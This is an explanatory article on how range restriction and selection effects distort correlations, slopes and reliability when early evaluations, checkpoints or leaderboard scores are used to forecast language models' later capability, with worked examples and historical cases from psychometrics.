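# Range restriction and selection effects when predicting later capability from early evaluations

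## What range restriction is and why it affects early evaluations

Range restriction occurs when scores vary less in the group being studied than in the population of interest. It usually weakens the correlation between a test and the performance it is meant to predict, sometimes so much that a useful test looks worthless. Psychologists have seen this problem for more than a century in data from armies, employers and universities, which have later performance records only for the people they accepted. It now affects early evaluations of language models because developers and forecasters mostly have data on models that already looked good.

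Suppose a forecaster has early benchmark scores for ten strong models and wants to know which will turn out best. Early scores predict later performance well across the whole range of models, weak and strong, but they hardly predict it among these ten, and the model that scored eighth turns out best. The test may be poor, or the ten models may be too alike on it for small differences in score to matter. The forecaster should drop a poor test but keep a good one, because it can still separate strong candidates from weak ones.

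### Early scores and later outcomes

An early score, X, is the result of an evaluation run before the outcome is known. The later outcome, Y, is the performance that X is used to forecast, measured afterwards or at a larger scale.

The early score for a language model often comes from a different, much smaller model. Training a large model is expensive, so developers train a small one with each option they are considering and assume the ranking will hold for large models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for choosing training text. They trained models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and found that the collections' ranking at 150 million parameters matched their ranking at 1 billion in about 80% of comparisons.

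An early score can also come from a checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved partway through training. In the *DataDecide* experiments, rankings from intermediate checkpoints were as good as rankings from fully trained models that had used the same amount of computation. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) uses early checkpoints to forecast a model's accuracy across an 18-fold increase in training computation. Outsiders usually have to start later, with the first benchmark result at a model's release, and try to forecast how the model will do on harder tests or in real work. They never see the models that the developer dropped during development.

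Each of these scores has a floor at chance level. Guessing on questions with four answer options, for example, gives 25%. Patel and colleagues note that small models and intermediate checkpoints can all have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks. Their scores are similar because the test is too hard for all of them, and an analyst who sees only the narrow spread could mistake them for models of nearly equal ability.

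A few statistical terms are needed from here on. The standard deviation (SD) measures spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and when scores follow a bell curve about two thirds of them lie within one SD of the mean. The correlation, r, measures how closely two scores move together, from -1 to 1. To compute it, express each score as a number of SDs above or below its own mean, multiply the two results for each candidate, and average the products over all candidates. The slope is how much the later outcome rises on average per unit of early score:

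slope = r × (SD of Y) / (SD of X)

A linear forecast uses the slope. Forecast error is the actual outcome minus the forecast, and its SD shows how far off a forecast typically is. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs of candidates that the early score puts in the same order as the later outcome, so random guessing would average 50%. Magnusson and colleagues' figure of 80% is a decision accuracy.

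### A running example

Suppose X and Y are standardised, with mean 0 and SD 1 in the full population of candidates, and have a correlation of 0.6 in that population. Suppose also that they are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the average of Y rises in a straight line with X, with the same scatter around the line everywhere. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, drew 5,000 cases from a population with the same correlation and plotted them. The points in such a plot form an ellipse that tilts upward to the right, dense in the middle and thin at the edges. Candidates with high early scores mostly do well later, but many candidates do much better or worse than their early scores predict.

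Because both SDs are 1, the slope equals the correlation, and the forecast rule is

expected Y = 0.6 × X

with a forecast error whose SD is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. The forecast line is flatter than the long axis of the cloud, which rises at 45 degrees. A candidate two SDs above average on the early test gets a forecast of 1.2 and not of 2. In raw percentages, if both tests had a mean of 50% and an SD of 10 points, a model with an early score of 70% would get a forecast of 62%, give or take 8 points.

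With a correlation of 0.6, which is respectable for a psychological test, the early score reduces the SD of the forecast error by only a fifth, from 1 to 0.8. The score is more useful for coarse sorting. About 93% of candidates who score exactly 2 on the early test go on to beat the population average, and decision accuracy over all pairs of candidates is about 70%. The 80% in *DataDecide* would correspond to a correlation of about 0.81 under the same bell-curve assumption, so the early test in the running example is somewhat weaker than the ten-benchmark average used in that paper.

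If the ten strong models from the puzzle all have early scores between 1.5 and 2, the forecast rises by only 0.3 across that band, from 0.9 to 1.2, while the scatter around the forecast still has an SD of 0.8. The early score therefore predicts little of the variation in their later capability. The table compares the whole population with all candidates in that band.

| | All candidates | Early score between 1.5 and 2 |
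|---|---|---|
| SD of the early score | 1 | 0.14 |
| Correlation | 0.6 | about 0.1 |
| Slope | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SD of forecast error | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Decision accuracy | 70% | 53% |

An analyst with only ten models could not reliably detect a correlation of 0.1. In more than a third of such groups, chance alone would make the correlation negative, and the models with better early scores would appear to do worse later. The test and the rule are the same as before, and about nine in ten of the models in the band will beat the population average, as their early scores predicted. But most of the information in the early score was already used to pick the ten, so an analyst who compared only those models could easily conclude that the test had failed.

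### From natural selection to language models

The mathematics of range restriction began in biology. Some statisticians of evolution had hoped that the correlation between two organs, such as the lengths of two bones, would be constant across all the races of a species and could serve to identify it. Karl Pearson found that it varied between local races, and in a 1903 paper he worked out how selection changes a correlation. Blanford (1902), who reviewed the paper for the Royal Society in *Referee's report by William Thomas Blanford*, did not question the importance of the problem but wrote that the paper had puzzled him more than it had enlightened him. Dunbar and Linn recount that Pearson's formulas became the basis of the usual corrections for range restriction.

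The clearest demonstration comes from the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War. They chose trainee pilots by their "stanine", a weighted composite of aptitude tests, and so normally had training results only for men who had done well on it. For one experimental group, they put men into pilot training whatever their scores. *Problems and Techniques* (Thorndike, 1947) reports that the stanine correlated 0.64 with success in training among all 1,036 of these men, but only 0.18 among the 136 who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. The correlation for a test of complex coordination fell from 0.40 to -0.03. The composite was the best predictor by a wide margin in the full group, but among the qualified men a single test, instrument comprehension, predicted better, with a correlation of 0.27.

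Thorndike warned that 136 cases are few and that the exact values are not particularly important. The small sample casts more doubt on the changed order of the tests than on the fall from 0.64 to 0.18, which is too large to attribute to sample size. The size of the fall also depends on how severe the cut is. The end-of-war standards would have excluded about 87% of the men. According to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's account of the program, 42% would normally have been excluded for low scores, presumably under an earlier, lower bar. A milder cut like that would have lowered the correlations less.

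University admissions raise the same difficulty. Harvard's freshmen nearly all have very high scores on the SAT admissions test. In *restriction of range*, deBoer imagines a Harvard administrator who finds very little correlation between these scores and freshmen's grades, and concludes that the university should stop asking for the test. deBoer adds that if every freshman had a perfect score, the correlation would be 0. Strictly, it would be undefined, because the calculation divides by an SD of zero. "Undefined" also describes the administrator's position better than 0 does, because a group with no spread in scores provides no evidence for or against the test.

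Graduate schools can be even more selective. *How selective are psychology graduate programs?* examined 253 doctoral programs in the United States and found that they admitted about 11% of applicants on average. This narrows the spread of Graduate Record Examination (GRE) scores among enrolled students, who are the only ones with grades to study. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* studied a psychology department that had admitted doctoral students without regard to their GRE scores. Its 138 enrolled students had almost the same spread of scores as its 204 applicants, and the correlations between GRE total and later performance ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, well above those usually reported. This was a single department with few students, and it may have differed from others in more than its admissions policy, but the result is in the same direction as the pilots'.

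Model developers are like the Army Air Forces before the experiment, because they test many options at small scale and train a large model only on the winner. Magnusson and colleagues point out that people had validated such choices by producing one impressive large model, or by predicting the scores of a few, without observing how the rejected options would have turned out. *DataDecide* corresponds to Thorndike's experimental group because it trained a large model on each of its 25 text collections, including those that had looked bad at small scale. This took roughly 820,000 hours on H100 processors, which explains why few developers do the same. The 25 collections are still not a random sample of possible training text, since they are well-known collections and variants of them.

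Magnusson and colleagues attribute high decision accuracy partly to a wide spread of results across text collections and partly to small differences between repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that decision accuracy across benchmarks correlated with the ratio of the spread of scores to the noise, at 0.79, but not with either one alone. A narrow range and a noisy test can therefore produce the same low decision accuracy, and further evidence is needed to tell which is responsible.

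### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that early scores "do not predict" later capability in a selected group could be about the correlation, the slope or the forecast.

The correlation between early scores and later capability is nearly always smaller in a group selected for high early scores than in the full population. When Dunbar and Linn kept only the upper half of their 5,000 cases by early score, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.398. This drop matters for ranking the selected cases, but it is not evidence against using the test as a first screen.

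The slope in that same upper half is the same as in the full group, because selection depended only on the early score. A forecaster who fitted the line there would have recovered the right rule, though with less precision. When selection depends on the later outcome, as in a data set that contains only models that became successful, the line in the selected group is too flat.

A forecast is biased when its errors do not average to zero. In the running example, the rule 0.6 × X is unbiased for the ten strong models, even though the correlation among them is weak. A forecaster who instead forecasts 2 from an early score of 2 will overshoot by 0.8 on average. Correlation cannot reveal this bias, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change their correlation with the outcomes.

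## Working out how the candidates were selected

Selection changes the correlation, the slope or both, depending on what it acted on. Before computing a correlation, analysts should therefore list the candidates missing from the data and what removed each one.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, published a short list of this kind. Its "time horizon" for a model is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. When METR moved to a new set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. Some, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. Others had been far from the frontier of capability at release and were unlikely to change the trend. This last reason matters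 for any study that uses the 14 to test whether early benchmark scores predict time horizons, because METR left out some models for being weak at roughly the thing to be predicted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR may skip some releases because of limited capacity. Those omissions could also bias a study, because an organisation short of time probably tests the most interesting models first rather than a random sample.

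Often nobody outside a project can work out how its candidates were selected. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a large model's performance from that of smaller ones, and found that many left out details others would need to replicate the work.

### What a cut does to the spread

Suppose that only the top 10% of candidates on some measure enter the data, and that the measure follows a bell curve with mean 0 and SD 1. The cutoff is then c = 1.28. The mean of the selected candidates, m, is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share kept:

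m = 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755

Their variance, which is the square of the SD, is

1 + c × m − m² = 1 + 2.249 − 3.080 = 0.169

Most of the selected candidates score just above the cutoff, so the cut removes 83.1% of the variance and the SD falls to √0.169 = 0.41.

Any other measure loses variance according to how closely it follows the one used for the cut. Call the measure used for selection Z, its correlation with the early score a, and its correlation with the later outcome b. The early score is then the sum of two parts: a × Z, and a remainder unrelated to Z. The cut shrinks the first part and leaves the remainder alone. The same holds for the later outcome, so in the selected group

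variance of X = 1 − 0.831 × a²

variance of Y = 1 − 0.831 × b²

covariance of X and Y = r − 0.831 × a × b

The covariance is the average product of the two scores' deviations from their means. Dividing it by the variance of X gives the slope, and dividing it by the product of the two SDs gives the correlation. These are Pearson's formulas, and applying them in reverse corrects for the range restriction.

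With r = 0.6, as in the running example, only a and b change with the method of selecting the top 10%. The third measure in the last row correlates at 0.7 with both the early score and the later outcome. The last column gives the scatter around the best straight line within each group.

| Top 10% chosen by | SD ratio of the early score (u) | Correlation | Slope | SD of errors around the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
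| No selection | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Early score | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Later outcome | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Sum of both | 0.58 | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
| Third measure | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

### Selection on the early score

If Z is the early score, then a = 1 and b = 0.6. The variance of X falls to 0.169 and the covariance to 0.6 × 0.169, so the slope is still 0.6. In a scatter plot, the cut removes every point to the left of a vertical line and no others, so the forecast error still has an SD of 0.8. As with the ten strong models, only the correlation gets worse.

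The imaginary Harvard administrator's mistake is an old one. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* recounts that the psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy".

The same cut can also make the better of two tests look like the worse one. In an example from Dunbar and Linn, the test used for selection has a correlation of 0.50 with later performance, a second test has a correlation of 0.45, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.50 with each other. If the top 70% are selected, the first test's correlation with performance among them is still slightly higher than the second's, at 0.38 against 0.37. If the top 60% are selected, it is lower, and if only the top 10% are selected, it is 0.23 against 0.31. An organisation that compared the two tests among its own recruits would be inclined to replace the better test with the worse one. This effect may also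 have contributed to the changed order of the tests among Thorndike's qualified pilots, although that group was small.

### Selection on the later outcome

Now suppose that the data contain only the winners, the top 10% by later outcome. The range of early scores narrows even though nobody used those scores to select the winners, because early scores predict outcomes and most winners had scored well early on. In the running example, only about one in ten winners has a below-average early score, compared with half of all candidates. The winners' early scores have a mean of 1.05 and an SD of 0.84.

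The correlation is again 0.29, because its formula treats X and Y alike, but the slope drops from 0.6 to 0.14. A candidate with an early score of 0 must beat its forecast by a wide margin to be among the winners, while one with an early score of 2 only has to beat its forecast slightly. These two kinds of candidate go on to average 0 and 1.2 in the full population, but about 1.6 and 1.9 among the winners. The weak starters who are left look almost as good as the strong ones because the weak starters who did as expected are missing.

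The small scatter around this line, 0.39, is misleading for the same reason. It measures how much winners differ from one another. For a forecaster who has an early score but does not yet know whether the candidate will win, the SD is still 0.8.

Researchers studying success often select on the outcome by starting with successful people and looking back at their records. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated this with a million imaginary students, all admitted to graduate school. The correlation between GRE score and performance was 0.50 among all the students, 0.24 among the top 5% by performance and 0.20 among the top 1%. His real-world example is a study of astronomers who had won competitive postdoctoral fellowships.

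### Selection on both scores: Berkson's paradox

If candidates enter the data for a high total of early score and later outcome, the correlation turns negative. For the sum of the two, a and b are both 0.894, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.831 × 0.8 = −0.065 and the correlation is −0.19. In the running example, the total has to be at least 2.29, so a candidate with an early score of 0.5 needs a later outcome of at least 1.79, while a candidate with an early score of 2 needs only 0.29. Among those selected, candidates with a low score on one measure therefore tend to have a higher score on the other. This is Berkson's paradox, which Joseph Berkson described in hospital patients. Selection on two things at once can create a negative relation between them or reverse a positive one.

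Sackett, Lievens and colleagues (2007), in *A cautionary note on the effects of range restriction on predictor intercorrelations*, measured how much the correlation between two test scores changes when an employer or a university selects people on the sum of those scores. They simulated 1,000 candidates who had taken two tests with a correlation of 0.50. Keeping the top half on one test reduced the correlation to 0.33, while keeping the top half on the sum reduced it to 0.05. When the two tests were uncorrelated to begin with, keeping the top half on the sum produced a correlation of −0.47.

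The effect is strongest when both scores have equal weight. When Sackett and colleagues gave one test three times the weight of the other, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.13, and with ten times the weight it fell only to 0.25. The effect is also much weaker when candidates must meet a separate cutoff on each test, because a high score on one can't make up for a low score on the other. With two cutoffs in sequence and half the candidates left at the end, the correlation was 0.35. In the running example, if the 10% who get in are those who meet the same cutoff on both the early score and the later outcome, the correlation among them is about 0.26, compared with −0.19 for selection on the sum. The analyst therefore needs to know whether one score could compensate for the other, as well as whether both counted.

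Sackett and colleagues also found the effect in real admissions data. Belgian medical and dental schools admitted students on a composite that included a science test and a cognitive ability test, and about 30% of candidates passed. Among the 1,787 who passed and enrolled, the two tests correlated at only 0.13, although tests of knowledge and general ability are usually strongly correlated. Correcting for the selection raised the correlation to 0.46. They also examined 62 correlations between job applicants' ability scores and interview ratings. The average was 0.19 where employers had selected people on at most one of the two measures, and 0.13 where they had used both or might have. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and the two sets of studies may differ in other ways.

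Sackett and colleagues point out that an employer cannot select on a composite of test score and job performance, because nobody has performed the job yet. They apply the paradox to pairs of early scores instead. It would appear among language models if a developer released only those with a high combined score on, for example, a coding benchmark and a reasoning benchmark. An analyst of the released models could then conclude that improving one skill comes at the expense of the other. Unlike an employer, someone who assembles a data set afterwards has both the early score and the later outcome, and may include a model because of either one.

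Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the development of AI. Its *Inclusion* sets out the criteria for marking models as notable in its database, which held 3,545 models in June 2026. A model needs to meet only one of several criteria, which include state-of-the-art performance, more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users and a high training cost. A notable model with modest benchmark results must therefore have qualified in some other way, perhaps by having many users. As a result, benchmark results will predict popularity less well among notable models than among all models, and the relation could even look negative.

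### Selection on a third measure

Candidates are often selected on something other than either score, such as a budget, a reputation or a test the analyst has never seen. If they are selected on a third measure that correlates 0.7 with both scores, the variance of each score falls to 0.593 and their covariance to 0.193, so the correlation and the slope are both 0.33.

The slope stays at 0.6 if the third measure predicts the later outcome only through its relation to the early score, which here means that b is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Candidates with the same early score then have the same prospects, however well they did on the third measure. If b is higher than 0.42, the third measure contains information about the outcome that the early score lacks, and the slope is too flat. If b is lower, the slope is too steep, and with b at 0.2 it would be 0.82.

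Epoch AI's *Overview* defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training computation at the time of their release. An analyst who uses these models to test whether benchmark scores at release predict later usefulness has a sample selected on a third measure, computation. This selection distorts the slope of usefulness on score if, among models with the same score at release, those trained with more computation tend to turn out more useful.

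Small's main simulations show how much the details of the selection rule matter. He gave each imaginary student a GRE score and an amount of research experience, unrelated to each other. Performance rose with both, with diminishing returns, and random noise made up half of its variance. Among all students, the GRE and experience each had a correlation of about 0.50 with performance. He then admitted 23% of the students under different rules. Because the rule combines the GRE with another predictor of performance, it is a third measure, distinct from both the GRE and performance.

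| Small's admission rule | GRE and performance | Experience and performance | GRE and experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone admitted | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Accurate prediction of performance | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.53 |
| Sum, equal weights | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.62 |
| Sum, GRE counted double | 0.03 | 0.43 | −0.54 |
| Separate cutoffs, equally strict | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Separate cutoffs, stricter on the GRE | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.00 |

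The GRE's correlation with performance falls by more than half among admitted students even when the committee predicts performance as well as the data allow, and it falls almost to zero when the committee counts the GRE double. A committee that counts the GRE double admits some students with high GRE scores and little experience, and their lack of experience lowers their performance. In the lower half of the students it admitted, the correlation between GRE and performance was −0.30, although in this simulated world a higher GRE score always raises expected performance. The formulas given earlier closely reproduce the equal-weights row, giving 0.19 for the GRE's correlation with performance and −0.62 for its correlation with experience.

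Selection can also raise a correlation. With the stricter cutoff on the GRE, the correlation between experience and performance rose from 0.50 to 0.54. The cutoff left most of the range of experience in place but removed much of the variation in performance that came from the GRE, so experience accounted for a larger share of the remaining variation. Small concludes that a strong correlation among admitted students can mean that the committee gave a variable too little weight. A developer who finds that a neglected benchmark predicts best among its released models should consider that explanation before deciding that the benchmark is the better test.

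These simulations use an invented formula for performance, so they cannot show how well the real GRE predicts anything. They do show that the correlation among admitted students can be near zero or negative even when the test predicts performance.

### Why the correlation cannot identify the case

Selecting the top 10% by early score and selecting the top 10% by later outcome both give a correlation of 0.29, so the correlation alone doesn't show which selection was used. A forecaster can fit a line to the group selected by early score and use it on new candidates, but a line fitted to the group selected by later outcome has less than a quarter of the right slope. Dunbar and Linn's plots show the same problem with a milder cut. In three separate selections, they kept the top half by early score, by later outcome, and by a third measure that had a correlation of 0.9 with the early score. The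 resulting correlations were 0.398, 0.412 and 0.414, and chance alone can produce differences of that size.

The spreads are more informative if the analyst knows what they were before selection. Small advises investigators to compare the variances in their sample with those in the wider population. If the SD of early scores has fallen to 0.41 of its original value and that of outcomes only to 0.84, the natural explanation is selection on the early score. The reverse pattern would suggest selection on the outcome. A scatter plot can also help, because a hard cut leaves a straight edge, which is vertical if the cut was on the early score and horizontal if it was on the later outcome. Dunbar and Linn's plot for the third measure has no edge, and the only sign of selection is that both scores vary less than they should. Analysts of AI systems often have only ten or twenty models, so an edge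 would be hard to see even if there were one.

How the data was collected is a more reliable guide to whether the slope is right than the data's statistics. The slope in the selected group is right if, of any two candidates with the same early score, the one that later did better was just as likely to get into the data as the other. The slope is usually too flat if the better performer was more likely to get in, and usually too steep if it was less likely. Selection on the early score always gives the two equal chances, while selection on the outcome, or on the sum of the early score and the outcome, always favours the better performer. The effect of selection on a third measure depends on whether that measure helps predict the outcome once the early score is known, and in which direction.

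### A checklist for data on AI models

The table applies this question to common ways in which models enter a data set.

| How the model got into the data | Selection on | Slope in the group |
|---|---|---|
| It won a small-scale comparison, and the small-scale score is X | Early score | Right |
| It passed an internal test, and that test is X | Early score | Right |
| It passed an internal test, and X is some other score | Third measure | Usually too flat |
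| Its developer released it because the finished model did well on Y | Later outcome | Too flat |
| It is near the top of a leaderboard, and the leaderboard score is X | Early score | Right, if developers published every entry |
| It is near the top of a leaderboard, and the leaderboard score is Y | Later outcome | Too flat |
| It had a high total of X and Y | Both | Too flat or negative |
| Its training run finished | Depends on why other runs stopped | Depends on why other runs stopped |

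The same leaderboard appears twice because which case it falls under depends on the question. An analyst who wants to forecast how useful a model will be at work can treat SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, as an early score, and taking only the top 20 entries still leaves a usable slope. If the analyst instead asks whether small-scale tests predicted which models would do well on SWE-bench Verified, the score is a later outcome, and taking only the top 20 badly flattens the slope.

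Leaderboard positions also depend partly on luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much ranking 173 models on SWE-bench Verified exaggerates the leaders' scores. They repeatedly ranked the models on random subsets of the tasks and measured how far the winner's score on each subset exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for subset size, they estimated the exaggeration at 0.9 percentage points for the two models tied at 79.2%. A forecasting rule fitted to observed scores already allows for this kind of luck, but a forecaster who treats 79.2% as the models' true ability will expect too much of them.

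The table's condition that developers published every entry does not always hold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, let some companies test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on it in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. To test the effect of luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who can choose which score to publish can gain a higher rank from it. The best of 27 entries can therefore have the same published score as a model entered only once but different prospects, and the data omit the 26 scores needed to distinguish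 them.

Databases can also leave out the early scores. Where a model exists in several sizes or checkpoints, Epoch AI's database gives preference to the version that used the most computation. This suits a history of large models, but it excludes many of the small versions and early checkpoints whose scores a forecaster would want to compare with the final result.

Unfinished training runs need the most investigation. If the developer stopped runs because their checkpoint scores were low, and those scores are X, the runs were selected on the early score and the slope is unaffected. If runs failed because training became unstable, the cause may also have affected how good the model would have become, in which case the runs were selected on a third measure, instability. Losing a run to a machine breakdown probably only shrinks the sample.

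*What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods for predicting the time until an event, shows how to report such gaps. Some of its 1,470 planned experiments did not finish. The authors traced the failures to numerical errors, time limits and lack of memory, and found them concentrated in particular methods on particular kinds of data. They then repeated the analysis using only the data sets on which every method had finished. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also introduces selection, because those data sets are probably smaller or easier than the rest.

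## Separating a noisy test from a narrow range

An analyst who knows how the candidates were selected still has to find out whether a weak correlation among them comes from a narrow range or a noisy test. Often both contribute, because the same amount of noise weakens the correlation more in a narrow group than in a wide one.

### True scores and reliability

As Traub and Rowley (1991) point out, a test score contains no error as a count of correct answers. Error comes in when someone uses the count to measure an ability, because a person of the same ability could have got a different count on another day. Classical test theory, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, writes this as

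observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a candidate would get over endless repetitions of the test. Errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores, so the variance of the observed scores is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. Reliability is the true scores' share of it:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

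Nobody can observe true scores, so analysts estimate reliability indirectly. *Reliability of a probabilistic knowledge structure* describes methods for doing this, including testing the same candidates twice. If the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability.

Noise in either score weakens the correlation between them. Spearman's attenuation formula, which Schmidt and Hunter (1999) treat as fundamental to measurement theory, gives the size of the effect:

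observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

In the running example, the observed correlation is 0.6. If the early score has a reliability of 0.8 and the later outcome 0.9, the true correlation is 0.6 / √0.72 = 0.71. If the early test alone were perfectly reliable, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.6 / √0.8 = 0.67.

Noise in the later outcome lowers the correlation without changing the slope, but noise in the early score flattens the slope, here from 0.75 per unit of true score to 0.6 per unit of observed score. A forecaster should use the flatter slope, because the next candidate's score will be just as noisy. The slope needs to change only if the noise in the early score does. For example, if all of that noise came from run-to-run variation and the forecaster began to average ten runs per model, the right slope would be about 0.73. *Implications of Direct and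 Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) likewise leaves the predictor's noise uncorrected when estimating how useful a test is in practice.

Using the attenuation formula to correct a correlation is risky when reliability is low, because it means dividing by a small and uncertain number. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, separately for 100 image classes. Some of their reliability estimates were slightly negative. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This more than halved the squared error in simulations with 500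 units, though few analysts of AI models have nearly that many.

The formula also assumes that the errors in X and Y are unrelated. Li and Ni found an error correlation of 0.28 between scores from the same training run, which makes the observed correlation too high.

### How a narrow range lowers reliability

Suppose the early score has a variance of 1 in the full population and a reliability of 0.8. Real differences then account for 0.8 of the variance and noise for 0.2. In a narrower group with half the SD, the variance is only 0.25. The test is as noisy as before, so noise still accounts for 0.2, which leaves 0.05 for real differences. Reliability has fallen from 0.8 to 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. With u for the SD ratio, the general formula is

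reliability in the narrower group = 1 − (1 − reliability) / u²

The textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives an equivalent formula and notes that a wider range of ability raises a test's reliability.

The next table applies this to the running example. It assumes that the group is narrow because its members are close in true ability, and that the later outcome depends on true ability in the same way in both groups.

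| | Full population | Narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the early score | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance from real differences | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Variance from noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reliability | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correlation of true ability with the later outcome | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Correlation of the early score with the later outcome | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Noise lowers the correlation by a tenth in the full population but by more than half in the narrower group. The slope also falls, from 0.6 to 0.15, because most of the remaining differences in score are noise.

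Reliability therefore depends on both the test and the group taking it, so a figure published for one group may not apply to another. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in which new facts can overturn earlier conclusions, tested eight models on 20 separate draws of its questions and found a reliability of 0.949. For a group of models whose scores are spread a third as widely, the formula gives about 0.54.

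The formula assumes that error variance is the same in both groups, which is only roughly true for percentage scores. With 100 questions, the SD due to the choice of questions is at most 5 points for a model that gets half of them right, and 3 points for one that gets 90% right.

More seriously, the formula assumes that selection did not act on the noisy score itself. The ten strong models violate this assumption because they were selected for early scores between 1.5 and 2. Their scores have an SD of 0.14, so the formula gives a meaningless reliability of about −9. When candidates all have nearly the same score, those with more ability must have had worse luck, so true scores and errors become negatively correlated. Hunter and colleagues give an example in which selection on the score produces a correlation of −0.47 between the two. Among the ten strong models, it would be about −0.94. Hunter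 and colleagues conclude that reliability is undefined for the scores used in selection.

Running the test again avoids this problem. The new errors are unrelated to the selection, so the formula works for the new scores. If the original reliability was 0.8, the ten models' true scores have an SD of about 0.42, three times that of their original scores. New scores would have an SD of about 0.61 and a reliability of 0.46, and their correlation with the later outcome would be about 0.26, compared with 0.1 for the original scores. A forecaster choosing among models that tied on a noisy test can therefore gain a good deal from repeating it.

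Repeating a test is also a good way to estimate its reliability in a selected group. Fife, Mendoza and Terry (2012), in *The Assessment of Reliability Under Range Restriction*, simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and compared three estimators of reliability. The correlation between test and retest scores was usually the best. As selection grew stricter, all three estimators lost more precision than the smaller number of candidates would explain.

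### Where the noise in model evaluations comes from

To measure any source of noise, an analyst repeats the evaluation with only that source changed and takes the SD of the results.

| Source of noise | How to repeat the evaluation | How to reduce the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of questions | Draw new questions, or resample the existing ones | More questions |
| Sampling of answers | Rerun the same model on the same questions | Several answers per question |
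| Training seed | Retrain from a different random start or data order | Several training runs |
| Checkpoint | Score several checkpoints from the end of training | Average over checkpoints |
| Prompt | Change the wording or the order of the options | Average over prompts |

Resampling, or bootstrapping, means drawing questions at random from the existing test, with repeats allowed, and scoring the model on each new set. Rerunning a model on a fixed set of questions cannot replace resampling. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, found a standard deviation of less than 0.5 points across three random seeds on every task measured. It warns against using that figure to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of questions is the main source of uncertainty.

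*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measures question noise and answer noise separately across many benchmarks. Question noise shrinks when two models answer the same questions, because a hard set lowers both scores. If the analyst ignores this overlap on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang typically found more answer noise than question noise in such paired comparisons.

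Small tests have the most answer noise. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, ran each benchmark three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. Scores varied most on a test with only 100 questions, where the SD averaged 3.1 points. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) found SDs of up to 4.3 points across three repeats of 64 agent tasks for GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An SD from three repeats is very uncertain. Wang recommends computing the variance of the answers to each question, then averaging across questions. In his example with 100 questions and five runs, this gave an estimate with about one five-hundredth of the variance.

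Retraining can add more noise than either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the resulting models on the same 1,000 questions. The spread between runs was roughly twice the 3.4-point margin expected from that number of questions.

Whether variation between training seeds counts as noise depends on whether the candidate is a training recipe or a finished model. A developer choosing a recipe will run it again at a larger scale with a new seed, so the effect of the first seed is noise. For a forecaster predicting how one finished model will perform at work, the seed's effect is part of that model's capability.

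Prompts raise a similar question about which results to average. Li and Ni tested models on multiple-choice science questions, using four wordings of the instructions and four orders of the answer options. They averaged over the wordings and orders, which are interchangeable, but separately reported results with and without solved examples in the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no solved examples but trailed it by 16.6 with two. Averaging those two results would have put Qwen2-1.5B 6.4 points ahead and hidden the reversal.

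### Signal and noise in 30 benchmarks

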